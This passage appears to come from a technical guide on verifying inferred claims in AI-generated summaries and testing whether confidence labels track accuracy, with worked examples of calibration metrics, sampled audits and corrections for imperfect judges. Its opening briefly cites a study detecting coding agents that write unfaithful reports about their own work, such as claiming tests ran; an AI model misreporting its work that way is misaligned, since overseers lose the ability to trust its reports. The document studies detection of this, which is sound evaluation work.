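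GPT-4o and o3-mini are old models, and newer tests give mixed results. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) presents FaithDetector, which checks the reports that AI agents write about their own programming work. It caught 87% of unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for a baseline, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A work report is a kind of summary, but it is probably easier to determine whether an agent ran a test than why appointments fell.

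Pavlíček and colleagues also gave the same evidence to ten open models from eight families. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% on FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, but only from 48% to 72% on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims. A program that answered "refuted" every time would have scored 66% on AVeriTeC. A model with 122 billion parameters did worse on AVeriTeC than a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family.

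A checker's score therefore depends heavily on the test. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of research on hallucination detection, treats each score as a property of the checker and the test together. The test's answer key can also be wrong. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines tests meant to measure truth that instead label answers by comparing them with a reference text, and finds that the resulting errors are mostly false alarms. Anyone choosing a checker for inferred claims should first try it on a sample of them that people have judged by the rule the checker is meant to apply. That sample also gives the checker's error rate, which is needed to correct later estimates based on its verdicts.

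### Why inferred claims are harder to check

High scores on existing tests may be weak evidence that a model can check inferences. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on claims from LLM-AggreFact, a widely used collection of nine test sets. Most of the roughly 24,000 explanations they analyzed involved finding a passage that matched the claim. No more than about 0.9% of cases in any set involved checking a sequence of steps. Few cases overall required combining information from several places, although about half did in one set of news summaries.

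The researchers kept only explanations that led to the verdict in the answer key. This excluded about a fifth of the claims, probably including many of the hardest, so their figures may understate how much reasoning the full collection requires.

They also give an example of what text matching can miss, in which a document states that water boils at 212°F and the claim is that it boils at 100°C. The large version of MiniCheck rejected the claim, although the two temperatures are the same. A much smaller model that wrote out its reasoning reached the correct verdict, even though it mistakenly equated 100°C with 100°F along the way.

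Checkers can be too lenient or too strict. On LLM-AggreFact, the small model's most common error was to accept a claim because it used the same words as the document. On scientific claims, 41% of its errors came from requiring explicit evidence for every part of a claim. For example, it rejected a correct claim about common and rare genetic variants because the document discussed the variants but did not mention the number of genomes.

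Pavlíček and colleagues found similar strictness in the 33 cases where their system had complete evidence for a definite verdict but answered "not enough information". The model itself withheld a verdict in 15 of these. In four, it skipped a necessary step, such as dividing two counts to check a percentage. In five, it did not conclude that one property ruled out another. For instance, when a passage called a film science fiction, the model did not infer that the film wasn't horror. This was arguably correct, since a film can be both. An AI model proposed these finer categories, so the exact counts are tentative.

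The other 18 cases came from rules the researchers had added to prevent unsupported verdicts. One rule required at least one passage that supported the claim by itself. In two cases, it overturned a correct verdict because two passages supported the claim only in combination. It would also reject "Missed appointments fell by 30%" if the February and April figures were in different paragraphs.

A checker that rejects everything the source does not state will reject every inferred claim, including those that follow from the source. Checkers also often make the opposite error, accepting a claim that does not follow, when the source discusses the subject without settling the question. Pavlíček and colleagues' system checked 65 claims for which the correct answer was "not enough information". It was wrong on 1 of the 39 claims whose subject did not appear in the evidence store, but on 15 of the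 26 for which the store contained facts about a related claim. An inferred claim in a summary almost always has related material in the source, as the causal claim does, so false acceptance is a serious risk.

### Checking premises and reasoning separately

A check suited to inferred claims separates the facts behind a conclusion from the reasoning that connects them:

1. List the premises, which are the facts that the conclusion relies on.
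2. Find each premise in the source and quote the passage, including any condition or hedge.
3. Write down any assumption needed to get from the premises to the conclusion.
4. Taking the premises as true, judge whether the conclusion follows, and whether the chosen rule allows the assumption.
5. Recompute any figures with a calculator or a short program.

The table applies these steps to three of the clinic claims.

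| Claim | Premises | Does the note state them? | Assumption | Does the conclusion follow? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments fell by 30%. | Patients missed 120 appointments in February and 84 in April. | Yes | None | Yes: (120 − 84) ÷ 120 = 0.30 | Supported |
| Online booking caused the fall. | Booking moved online in March. Missed appointments then fell. | Yes | Nothing else explains the fall. | Only with the assumption, which the note gives no reason to accept | Not supported |
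| The second clinic will switch in June. | The clinic will switch if the board agrees. The board will agree. | Only the first | None | Yes, if both premises are true | Not supported |

The causal claim is the most likely to fool a checker that only looks for matching text, because the note states both of its premises. A reader can test the reasoning by looking for a situation in which the note is true and the conclusion is false. Suppose two doctors were on leave in April, so the clinic offered 840 appointments instead of the 1,200 it had offered in February, and patients missed one in ten in both months. This is consistent with the note, and the number of missed appointments would fall from 120 to 84 even if online booking had no effect.

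The closed phone line is another possible explanation, because some patients who would have missed their appointments may not have managed to book at all. A checker using the permissive rule would have to decide how likely these alternatives are, but under the strict rule one realistic alternative is enough to reject the claim.

The reasoning behind the June claim is sound, but a premise is missing. The note does not report the board's decision, which can't be inferred from the other sentences. The two faults need different corrections. Restoring the condition would correct the June claim, but the causal claim needs new evidence or has to be stated as a guess.

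Recording the assumption also helps when two annotators dispute a claim such as "Older patients find online booking hard", because they can see exactly where they disagree.

The final verdict should come from these entries rather than from a separate request to the model. In five of the cases that Pavlíček and colleagues examined, the judge's reasoning correctly showed that a claim was false, but its formal verdict was "supported". In one case, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions, and the judge had found a sentence contradicting it and marked that sentence correctly. A program that derived the verdict from the judge's assessment of each passage would have been right in all five cases. For the clinic summary, a program could mark a claim as supported only if the source contains every premise and the reasoning passes.

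Only indirect evidence suggests that splitting the task this way improves accuracy. Ferracane and colleagues had ChatGPT look for each type of error with a separate prompt, including one for circumstantial inferences, and then verify what it had found. With a few examples in the prompt, this method scored 70% on summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, compared with 65% for a single general prompt. It was noticeably better at finding circumstantial inferences, but it still found only 31% of the unsupported text that annotators had marked.

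More steps can also create more errors. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a search procedure that split a claim into up to four linked questions and required a source quotation for each answer. It was 14 to 23 points less accurate than a single search. Much of the gap arose because the small model often failed to produce a valid plan or answer, and the researchers counted each failure as an error. The procedure was for finding evidence rather than judging an inference, but the result is a reason to keep the form short and have a person review the entries that a model leaves incomplete.

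### Checking whether a summary keeps the source's certainty

Everything in the June claim comes from the note, but the claim is more certain than the note. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) have a judge answer a checklist of 30 questions about a summary, six of which deal with this kind of fault. They call these six "Certainty Calibration", but here the term refers to how well the summary's wording matches the source's, not how well confidence matches accuracy. The table paraphrases the questions and gives an example of each fault. Some of the examples assume a slightly different note.

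| Question | Example of the fault |
|---|---|
| Does the summary state as definite something that the source leaves uncertain or conditional? | "The second clinic will switch in June." |
| Does it add words of confidence or precision that the source does not justify? | "The figures prove that online booking works." |
| Do its probabilities and frequencies match the source's? | The note calls a delay "possible", and the summary calls it "likely". |
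| Does it leave out hedges such as "may" or "suggests"? | The note says reminders "may" have helped, and the summary says they helped. |
| Does it attribute claims to the same people or evidence as the source? | "Everyone agrees that older patients are unhappy." |
| Does it turn a hypothesis or an early finding into an established fact? | A manager's theory about the fall becomes the reason for it. |

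These questions might not catch the causal claim, because the note contains no view about the cause that the summary could exaggerate. Another question on the checklist covers this claim, which is whether the summary adds a causal relationship that the source does not state, imply or support.

The judge scores each question from 1 to 10. A program averages the scores for each group of six questions, and a small neural network trained on human verdicts turns the averages into a decision. Sheth and colleagues tested the method on summaries of BBC news articles in eight languages other than English. With the largest Qwen judge, balanced accuracy averaged 74.9%, compared with 70.1% for a simple prompt. It was 74.3% when the judge weighed its own answers without the trained network, so a user could get most of the benefit without collecting human labels.

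The checklist raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85.5% in Spanish, but did worse than the simple prompt in Burmese. These scores cover all 30 questions, so they don't show how well the six certainty questions work alone.

Anyone using the full checklist for inferred claims should also reword the question about whether the summary contains claims that the source does not explicitly support. With the current wording, the 30% fall would count as a fault. Changing it to "claims that the source neither states nor implies" would avoid this.

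### Agreement between repeated answers

Some checks don't use the source. SelfCheckGPT, for example, compares several answers from the same model and treats inconsistency as a sign of hallucination. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a comparison of checkers that need little computation, notes that this method works with models whose internal workings are hidden, but takes several times as much computation as producing one answer.

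To use the method on the clinic summary, someone would have the model summarize the note ten times, with settings that let the wording and content vary. A program would then count how many of the other summaries agree with each claim in one of them. If only one summary mentions a shortage of money, the model probably invented it, because an invention with no basis in the note is unlikely to recur by chance.

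A sound inference can also appear in only a few summaries. For example, two of the ten summaries might give the 30% figure while the others report the fall from 120 to 84. A program that counted repetitions would give the percentage a low score. Checking whether the other summaries are compatible with the claim would work better, but a summary that omits a subject is compatible with almost any claim about it.

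Agreement among the ten summaries doesn't establish that the source supports the causal claim. The summaries aren't independent evidence, because they all come from the same model. If that model tends to present one event as the cause of the next, it may make the claim in all ten.

A model can repeat a wrong verdict just as consistently when it does read the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues ran their main check twice with identical requests, and 20 of the 293 verdicts changed. The first run had produced 73 wrong verdicts, so at least 53 of them must have stayed the same, and repeating the check would not have exposed those errors. The researchers had chosen settings meant to minimize variation, so this did not test how much verdicts vary under more random sampling.

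Voting can help with errors that vary from one vote to the next. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* includes a vote in which the judge sees the same evidence five times, with the passages in a different order each time. This reduces the influence of any one order, but if the judge reads "after" as "because" every time, all five votes will support the causal claim.

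## Measuring whether the labels track accuracy

To calculate a calibration error for the label "high", a tester must first assign it a probability. If 8 of 10 claims labeled "high" are correct, the model was overconfident if "high" meant 90% and underconfident if it meant 75%. Discrimination is easier to test because the labels "low", "moderate" and "high" are already ordered, so a tester can check whether correct claims tend to have higher labels than incorrect ones without assigning any probabilities.

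The order can come from behavior as well as words. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. The researchers scored the four combinations from 0 (withdraw, no bet) to 3 (keep and bet), and tested the ranking without assigning a probability to any combination.

### Giving each word a probability

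The simplest solution is to assign each confidence label a probability in the prompt. The calibration error then depends partly on how well the model follows those definitions.

Another solution is to leave the words undefined and report how often claims with each label are correct. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* for phrases such as "fairly certain", using seven models and seven sets of questions. They measured the accuracy of answers containing each phrase, then checked whether it held for new questions. The average calibration error was 8 points on new questions from the same set but 18 points on other sets. The phrases' ranking by accuracy also changed between sets, with an average correlation of only 0.21, where 1 means the same order.

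These were older models answering questions in their own words, so three defined labels in a summary might be more stable. But a clinic that has measured the accuracy of "high" on short notes should measure it again before relying on the figure for long medical records.

A third solution treats each phrase as a range of probabilities. "Maybe" and "exactly equal probability" both suggest about 50%, but "maybe" covers a wider range. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) represent each phrase as a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 that shows how strongly people associate the phrase with each probability. They fitted the curves to survey responses from 142 radiologists for medical phrases and from 123 people, mostly students, for everyday ones.

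To calculate calibration error, they divide the scale into narrow bins and split each answer among them according to its curve. Suppose, for simplicity, that "moderate" is spread evenly from 60% to 80%, so half of each claim counts in a 60–70% bin and half in a 70–80% bin. If 7 of 10 "moderate" claims are correct, accuracy is 70% in both bins, but average confidence is 65% in one and 75% in the other. The calibration error is 5 points, but it would be zero if "moderate" meant exactly 70%.

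The result depends on whether the curves describe the survey respondents' understanding of the phrases or the model's. On science questions, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.20 with everyday phrases and curves from the survey, but 0.11 with phrases and curves that GPT-4o had generated. The phrases differed as well as the curves, so the curves may not explain the whole improvement. The survey curves are better for testing a summary, because a reader doesn't know what probability the model attaches to "likely". Such curves are most useful for hedges in ordinary prose. If a summary prints a definition beside each label, the tester can use the defined values instead and also report the accuracy of each label.

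### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

The 30 labeled claims from the first section can show how the three usual measures work.

| Label | Defined probability | Claims | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Low | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of claims in each group:

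ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

The gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and each group has a third of the claims, so ECE is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4) ÷ 3, or about 0.27. When confidence is a number, testers usually sort the claims into ten equal bins. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that the result depends on the number of bins. With word labels, testers don't have to choose a number of bins because each label can be its own group.

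ECE is too high in small samples. Even if the true accuracies were exactly 90%, 70% and 50%, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.10 with ten claims per label. A score of 0.27 is well above that, but a score of 0.12 would be weak evidence of poor calibration.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in a claim, c, and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not:

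Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (c − y)²

A correct "high" claim adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and an incorrect one adds 0.81. The totals are 1.7 for the "high" claims, 3.3 for "moderate" and 2.5 for "low", so the score is 7.5 ÷ 30, or 0.25. Lower scores are better, and a model that put 50% on every claim would also score 0.25. As Zhao and colleagues point out, poor calibration and poor discrimination both worsen the score, so a bad score doesn't show which caused it.

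AUROC measures discrimination alone. It compares every correct claim with every incorrect one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct claim has the higher label + half the ties) ÷ all pairs

Pairing each of the 13 correct claims with each of the 17 incorrect ones gives 221 pairs. The correct claim has the higher label in 156 pairs, and 49 pairs are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (156 + 24.5) ÷ 221, or 0.82, while guessing would give 0.5. Redefining the labels as 95%, 60% and 20% would change ECE and the Brier score but leave AUROC the same.

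Verbal labels produce many ties, and so does numeric confidence. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on one dataset, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. They also show that how ties are handled can determine which method looks best. When they measured how accuracy rises as a program discards the least confident answers, one method ranked first of five if they drew straight lines between the results at the few possible cutoffs, and last if they did not.

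The table shows why the straight lines are misleading. Discarding the "low" claims leaves 20 claims that are 60% correct, and also discarding the "moderate" ones leaves 10 that are 80% correct. A straight line between these points predicts 70% accuracy for someone who keeps 15 claims. But the labels don't distinguish among the "moderate" claims, and choosing five of them at random would give 67% on average.

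### When every claim is "high"

Expected calibration error (ECE) can give useless labels a better score than useful ones, because a model that gives every claim the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose that 90 of 100 claims are correct. Model A labels all of them "high", defined as 90%. Model B labels 80 claims "high", of which 78 are correct, and 20 claims "low", defined as 50%, of which 12 are correct. Model A has an ECE of 0 and Model B has an ECE of 0.08, where lower is better, even though only Model B's labels help readers tell which claims are more likely to be wrong.

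| Model | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.074 | 0.83 |

Model A has the better ECE, but its labels don't help a reader find the ten errors. Eight of those errors are among the 20 claims that model B labeled "low". For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, reports all three measures together.

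Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, measured a similar case with photographs of food instead of summaries. Qwen2-VL-2B chose the name of each dish from four options and stated its confidence. On clear photographs, its accuracy was 99%, its ECE was about 0.09 and its AUROC was 0.49. That AUROC is unreliable because 99% accuracy on about 100 photographs leaves only one error. Very dark photographs provide stronger evidence. Accuracy on them fell to 22%, but average stated confidence was still 87%, and ECE rose to 0.65. ECE was low on the clear photographs only because the model was nearly always right.

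Stated claims, which are usually correct, can hide poor labels on inferred claims in the same way. If 15 of model A's 100 claims were inferred and only six of those were correct, its ECE would still be zero overall but 0.5 for the inferred claims. The test should therefore score inferred claims separately.

AUROC can also overstate how informative labels are when they hardly vary. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models scored between 0.53 and 0.68, although they gave the top confidence to roughly 87% to 97% of their answers. Their entire advantage over guessing came from the few remaining answers. A count of how many claims received each label would show this lack of variation.

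### Auditing a sample of claims

All these measures need a verdict on each claim, and checking every claim by hand is expensive. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, describe a stratified audit, in which people check a random sample from each confidence group. The tester multiplies the accuracy found in each group by that group's share of all the claims and adds the results:

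Overall accuracy = Σ (share of claims with the label × accuracy in the checked sample)

In an invented example, a model has made 1,000 inferred claims and labeled 700 "high", 250 "moderate" and 50 "low". The clinic can check only 200, so it randomly picks a fifth of the claims with each label.

| Label | All claims | Checked | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 140 | 126 | 90% | 84% to 94% |
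| Moderate | 250 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| Low | 50 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 24% to 76% |

The overall accuracy estimate is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.50, or 83%. It is valid even if the labels are badly calibrated, because the labels are used only to group the claims, and each group's accuracy is estimated from random checks. Checking only the "low" claims would give an estimate of 50%.

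The standard error, a measure of how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is about 2.3 points here, so the overall accuracy is probably between 79% and 87%. This range assumes random sampling. Without that assumption, we could conclude from the audit's 166 correct and 34 incorrect claims only that the overall accuracy is between 16.6%, if every unchecked claim were wrong, and 96.6%, if every one were right.

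The last column of the table uses the Wilson interval. For a sample of n claims with accuracy p, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval

If someone repeated the audit many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this formula or a Bayesian equivalent for small samples. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails badly when n is small. If all ten "low" claims had been correct, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if ten checks had proved that every claim with that label was correct.

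The audit shows that "low" claims are less accurate than "high" ones, but the "low" interval is too wide to show whether they are also less accurate than "moderate" ones. The clinic could learn more about the "low" label by dividing its checks more evenly, with 75 "high" claims, 75 "moderate" ones and all 50 "low" ones. It would then know the accuracy of the "low" claims exactly. The standard error of the overall estimate would rise only from 2.3 to 2.5 points.

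Equal sampling can increase error much more when the groups differ greatly in size. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The model's true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 human labels, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 2.46 points when each group's sample was proportional to its size, and 4.56 points when the samples were as equal as possible. Equal sampling used many checks on rare confidence levels and too few on the levels that contained most of the answers.

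The benefit of stratifying by confidence at all was smaller, a saving of about 50 checks. By the usual formula, a plain random sample of 200 answers would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, and it would need about 250 answers to match the proportional audit. A plain random sample would do almost as well for someone who only wants overall accuracy. The main reason to stratify a test of confidence labels is to guarantee enough checks for each label.

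Errors also tend to cluster in the same summaries, as they did in Google's AI Overviews. Random sampling accounts for this if the clinic only wants the accuracy of these 1,000 claims. If it wants to predict the accuracy of future summaries, it will get a less precise estimate from 200 claims in 20 summaries than from 200 claims in 200 summaries. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar case, with several questions about each passage, and found that only a Bayesian method that modeled the grouping gave reliable intervals at every sample size they tried.

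### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A language model can judge all 1,000 claims in place of people, but the share it accepts is not the share that is correct. Let s be the share of correct claims that the judge accepts, a the share of incorrect claims that it accepts, and q its overall acceptance rate. If the true accuracy is t, then:

q = s × t + a × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

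t = (q − a) ÷ (s − a)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of all claims, 97% of correct ones and 40% of incorrect ones. The corrected accuracy is (0.90 − 0.40) ÷ (0.97 − 0.40), or about 0.88. As a check, if 877 of the 1,000 claims are correct, the judge accepts 851 of those and 49 of the 123 incorrect ones, for a total of 900, or 90%. The formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease.

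An uncorrected judge can also make good labels look weak. If the true accuracies are 90%, 70% and 50%, this judge would accept 91% of "high" claims, 80% of "moderate" ones and 69% of "low" ones. The difference between "high" and "low" shrinks from 40 points to 23 because the judge accepts many of the wrong claims labeled "low".

The correction needs good estimates of s and a, which come from claims that people have also checked. Suppose the 40% estimate of a came from 20 incorrect claims, of which the judge accepted eight. The Wilson interval for a runs from 22% to 61%, so the corrected accuracy could be anywhere from about 80% to 91%, even if s and q were known exactly. Running the judge on more claims would not narrow that range. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a weaker judge, where s is 90% and a is 30%. In that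 example, it takes about 200 human-checked answers to get an interval narrower than 10 points, even with unlimited judging.

The correction becomes unstable when s and a are close, because it divides by their difference. It can also mislead if the error rates come from a different model's output. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judge assess two models' answers to biology questions. The difference between s and a was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. In one comparison that used shared error rates, the corrected estimate ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence.

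A judge's error rates could differ between labels in the same way, since wrong claims labeled "high" may be more plausible than wrong claims labeled "low". The tester should hide the labels from the judge and, if the budget allows, estimate s and a separately for each label.

Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, was more stable with weak judges. It starts with the accuracy people found in a random sample of claims, then adjusts it if the judge's acceptance rate differs on the remaining claims. The less useful the judge's verdicts are, the smaller the adjustment. Each model needs its own human-checked sample, so old samples can't be reused.

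Since a judge needs human labels too, it may not save any. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs of judge and answering model. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairs needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit of the same precision. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, none did. Their formula for the number of labels a direct audit needs, divided by the number the judge needs, is:

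t(1 − t)(s − a)² ÷ [t√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − t)√(a(1 − a))]²

Using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed when the ratio is above 1. In the example, the ratio is about 0.80, so the clinic would need about a quarter more human labels with the judge than if its staff checked a random sample of claims. This estimate is optimistic because the formula assumes free, unlimited judging and leaves out the work of finding enough incorrect claims to estimate *a*.

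An accurate judge doesn't always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its ratio was 0.25, so an audit using it would have needed four times as many human labels as a direct audit. When most answers are right, a judge can be accurate by accepting nearly all of them, which does little to identify the wrong ones. The best ratio, 1.45, came from GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Results also vary by task. Lee and colleagues found no judge that beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier test.

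Unlike these tests, inferred claims in summaries have no answer keys or recorded human preferences, and the people who check them make mistakes. Choi and colleagues show that the same correction applies to human verdicts. If annotators accept 95% of correct claims and 10% of incorrect ones, a true accuracy of 83% will appear as about 81%. But if the annotators' error rates are unknown, one verdict per claim generally isn't enough to recover the true accuracy. The clinic could estimate those rates by having a more careful reviewer recheck some accepted and some rejected claims.

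## What studies have found about labels and accuracy

Apparently no one has yet published a direct test, in which a model labels the inferences in its own summary and people check each one against the source. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes close. A model decides whether a source supports a claim from the AggreFact benchmark and gives its confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt tells the model to accept anything a reader can clearly and unambiguously infer from the source, which is close to the strict rule. But the model is checking someone else's claim, and its score describes its own verdict, so a confidence of 95 in the verdict "false" means the claim is probably unsupported.

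The evidence on whether labels track accuracy therefore comes from related tasks. In the two most relevant studies, models read a text, inferred something the text often didn't state, and attached a word label to the inference.

### Fans' ratings inferred from their comments

In April 2026, Hong and colleagues published a study in which GPT-4.1 read baseball fans' comments and inferred how each fan had rated the day. The fans had given their ratings in the same survey, so the researchers could check every inference.

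| Label | Inferred ratings | Exactly right | Within one point | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,166 | 50.4% | 81.5% | 0.87 points |
| Medium | 4,262 | 16.1% | 47.3% | 1.88 points |
| Low | 0 | | | |
| All | 10,428 | 36.4% | 67.5% | 1.29 points |

Inferences labeled "high" were correct more often than the others. If a rating within one point counts as correct, 71% of the correct inferences were labeled "high", compared with 34% of the incorrect ones. That gives an AUROC of about 0.69, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

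"Within one point" is a lenient test for this group because so many fans were happy. A program that guessed 9 for everyone would have come within one point about 65% of the time. Unlike those guesses, GPT-4.1's inferred ratings rose and fell with the real ones (a correlation of 0.82). But it came within one point for 83% of fans who gave a 9 or 10 and for only 54% of those who gave a 7 or 8. If the happiest fans also wrote the clearest comments, inferences labeled "high" were more accurate partly because they were the easiest cases, and the accuracy gap between the labels could be different in a less happy group.

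GPT-4.1 never used "low", so in practice the scale had two levels. It was also instructed to return no rating if the comment gave too little evidence, a condition that overlaps with the definition of "low", but it did so for only 20 to 25 comments in each run.

Some inferences labeled "high" were badly wrong. One fan wrote "A 10 but rating this exact game a 2", and GPT-4.1 inferred a 2 when the fan's rating was 10. Another wrote that they loved the game and praised how the club handled a rain delay, and GPT-4.1 inferred a 9 when the fan had given the day a 1. The first error is a misreading, because the comment contains the right answer. A test of summaries would usually count the second inference as correct, because the comment supports it. These figures, however, measure whether labels predict the truth, and labels might be better or worse at predicting whether the text supports an inference.

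All three researchers work for Dimension Labs, a data company. They ran the study on its platform and recommend that its customers' analysts use the label as a filter. The sample is 9,977 fans in the paper's text and about 10,400 in its tables, though a difference of that size could hardly explain the 34-point gap between "high" and "medium". The more important limit is that the study covers only one model and one subject.

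### Categories inferred from laboratory records

*Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (Van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues, 2026) is a study of seven models by researchers at the drug company AstraZeneca and several Swedish universities. Each model read descriptions of laboratory tests and inferred what kind of test each one was, such as whether it used whole cells or purified molecules. The models also labeled their confidence and cited their evidence. The researchers compared the answers for 1,097 tests with the categories in a public database.

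For every model, answers labeled "high" disagreed with the database at most 5% of the time. Answers labeled "medium" disagreed 33% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. The other five models never used "medium".

Those two rates must come from a small minority of answers. Claude disagreed with the database on under 4% of the tests overall, so at most about 11% of its answers can have had the label "medium". The limit for GPT-OSS is about 4%. A second task, with 308 tests, was to infer how the laboratory detected its result. The models spread their labels more widely on this task, and disagreement was at most 10% for answers labelled "high" and greater for the other labels.

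Six records in the second task contained almost no information about the method, and a senior curator judged that nobody could infer it from the text. The models labeled every usable answer for these records "low" confidence. They still guessed, some on the grounds that tests of this kind commonly use fluorescence, but a reader would have known from the label not to rely on the guess.

The confidence labels were less reliable when models had the evidence but reasoned wrongly from it. In one test, models had to classify the malaria parasite, a single-celled organism that counted as "organism-based" under the prompt's definitions. Four of the seven models answered "cell-based" with high confidence, although some of them cited passages about the parasite. The causal claim in the clinic summary similarly draws a faulty conclusion from genuine passages.

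The database also contained errors, so the real error rate for "high" answers may be lower than 5%. Most of the models disagreed with the database on 43 tests, and 29 of these had a second category from a more careful review. The models' majority answer matched the second category in 17 of the 29. The researchers also sent 17 disputed tests to the curator, who agreed with the models on six immediately and on six more after seeing their evidence. Seeing that evidence made the curator's verdicts less independent, and there was only one curator.

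### Confidence in individual biographical claims

Unlike the previous two studies, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested texts with several claims. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave each claim a confidence from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with Wikipedia without seeing the confidence scores. DeepSeek wrote from memory, so the claims are not inferences from a source, but the format resembles a labeled summary.

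Wikipedia supported 83 of the claims and contradicted five. Average confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones, and the AUROC was 0.884. With only five contradicted claims, a single one can move the AUROC by up to 0.2. One of the five had a confidence of at least 0.90.

The articles didn't settle the other 12 claims, and the researchers left these out of the comparison. The AUROC of 0.884 therefore measures only how well confidence separates claims that Wikipedia confirms from claims it contradicts. The omission would matter a great deal for a summary, because an inference that the source doesn't settle is unsupported. The causal claim and the money claim are both of this kind.

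Claude first marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers changed 15 of those verdicts after reading all 20 claims. They didn't describe a similar check of the claims that Claude had marked as supported.

### Short questions, reworded requests and wrong answer keys

Meyer and colleagues' results for short questions look even better. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 100 trivia questions and stated their confidence with each answer. The AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, far above the 0.55 that Cacioli found for a small model on trivia. Stated confidence was also close to accuracy, with calibration errors of about 3 points for DeepSeek and 5 for Claude. However, DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, so these scores depend on few wrong answers.

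The researchers then kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again in different words. One version asked for the chance that the answer was correct, and another for the chance that it was wrong. Scores differed from those in an earlier request by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8 because of the wording alone. No wording was best for both models. A paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowered Claude's from 0.959 to 0.927.

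Asking the models the same question again was a less accurate way to predict errors than asking how confident they were. When the researchers collected three more answers to each question and used the level of agreement as the confidence score, the AUROC fell to 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three new answers, and Claude repeated two of its eight.

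Meyer and colleagues also read every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's were right. For example, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. They also dropped one question, about the origin of French fries, because the answer is in dispute. These corrections matter because the test had so few errors, and a correct, confident answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. But the researchers didn't check the answers marked right, so any errors among them still counted as correct, and the check could only make the models look better.

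### Confidence in verdicts about a text

When models have to decide whether a text meets a stated standard, their confidence distinguishes correct from incorrect decisions much less reliably. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested seven open models on more than 22,000 students' answers to science questions. For each answer, the model decided whether the student had made a particular point and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. This task is much like deciding whether a source supports a claim, since a student may make the point without using the expected words.

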